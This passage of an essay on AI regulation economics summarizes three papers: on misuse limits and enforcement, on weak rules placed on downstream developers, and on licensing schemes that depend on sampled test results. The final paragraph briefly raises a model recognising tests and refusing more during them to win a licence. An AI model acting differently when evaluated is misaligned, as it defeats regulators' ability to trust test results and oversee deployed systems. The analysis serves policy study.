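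When the chance of detection is 10 per cent, tightening the limit from 5 to 2.5 per cent raises total harm by about 18 per cent. The five developers that still comply do $125 million less harm between them, but the two that stop complying do $300 million more. A regulator that halved the limit to leave a margin for undetected misuse would therefore increase total harm. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the same change halves total harm.

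The result depends on developers abandoning all their safeguards once they break the rule. If the two that gave up had stayed at 5 per cent, total harm would have fallen to $825 million. A regulator can encourage developers to keep partial safeguards by fining small shortfalls less than large ones. The EU has some room to do this because its fines depend on the nature, gravity and duration of a violation. Developers also keep some safeguards for their own reasons, such as their reputation. The example therefore supports matching a limit to the regulator's ability to enforce it, but gives little support to weak limits in general.

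### A weak rule on the wrong company

A rule can also backfire when everyone obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Each can spend money to make the system safer. Costs rise with the square of the improvement, and the companies share revenue that rises with the final level of safety.

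In the simplest case that Laufer and colleagues analyze, two companies get equal shares of the revenue, and without regulation each adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. Now suppose a regulator requires the second company to deliver at least 0.49. The first company, the builder, can then add nothing, because the second will still make a small profit if it supplies all 0.49 itself. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. In this case, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, so the loss can be as much as a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this family of models, for every revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the second company lowers safety.

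Setting a minimum for both companies avoids the problem. If the builder must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each company wanted the other to invest more in safety but could not trust it to do so, and the rule makes that commitment credible. This resembles Anthropic's complaint about pausing alone and suggests why a company might drop a voluntary commitment while still wanting a law that binds everyone.

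The model applies only partly to misuse. It assumes that customers pay for safety, but the victims of an attack are usually strangers to both companies, so a developer may earn little from protecting them. If it would spend nothing on safety without regulation, it has no safety spending to cut. The EU's code also places its duties on the company that builds the AI model, and under this analysis at least part of them belong there. The danger would be greater if a government relied on the companies that build products on an AI model to filter out misuse.

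### Developers that know more than the regulator

Regulators also have to judge systems that they know much less about than the developers do. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) asks when a regulator that sees only a sample of a system's outputs can exclude every provider that breaks a rule and admit every provider that follows it. In the paper's scheme, a provider pays to enter the market, and its test results determine how much its licence lets it earn.

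For example, suppose entry costs $10 million, and a provider can earn $11 million if a spot check finds no failure and nothing if it finds one. A provider with a 5 per cent chance of failing expects to earn $10.45 million and enters, while one with a 20 per cent chance expects $8.8 million and stays out. The regulator doesn't have to know each provider's chance of failing, because the riskier provider chooses not to enter.

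Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can work perfectly only if the set of failing results includes its boundary and a random mixture of failing systems always fails too. Many sensible rules don't meet the mixture condition. Suppose a regulator allows an evasion rate of at most 5 per cent in biology and 5 per cent in cybersecurity. One model has rates of 8 and 0 per cent, another has 0 and 8, and both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of them at random averages 4 per cent in each field and passes, without improving either model. If the regulator bans such mixtures on the basis of test results, it also has to reject an honest provider whose single model has a 4 per cent rate in both fields, because the results look the same.

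The mixture is worse if misusers can tell which model is answering, because they will save their important requests for the weaker one. Otherwise, the average of 4 per cent is accurate.

A single limit on the sum of the two rates would avoid the problem, because the rates add up to 8 per cent for both models and for any mixture of them. A limit on total expected harm would also work, because it adds up harms in the same way. Separate limits for each risk, like those the EU code requires, generally don't prevent the problem, although the code also requires developers to find the overall risk acceptable.

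Singh and colleagues assume that providers are rational, know their own systems and care about average profit. They tested the scheme on rules about fairness and misleading patterns in data, where the regulator can draw a fair sample of how a system behaves. For misuse, the regulator would have to draw a fair sample of attackers. The scheme also relies on test results reflecting the service's normal behaviour, so a model that recognises tests and refuses more requests during them could earn a licence that its normal behaviour would not justify.
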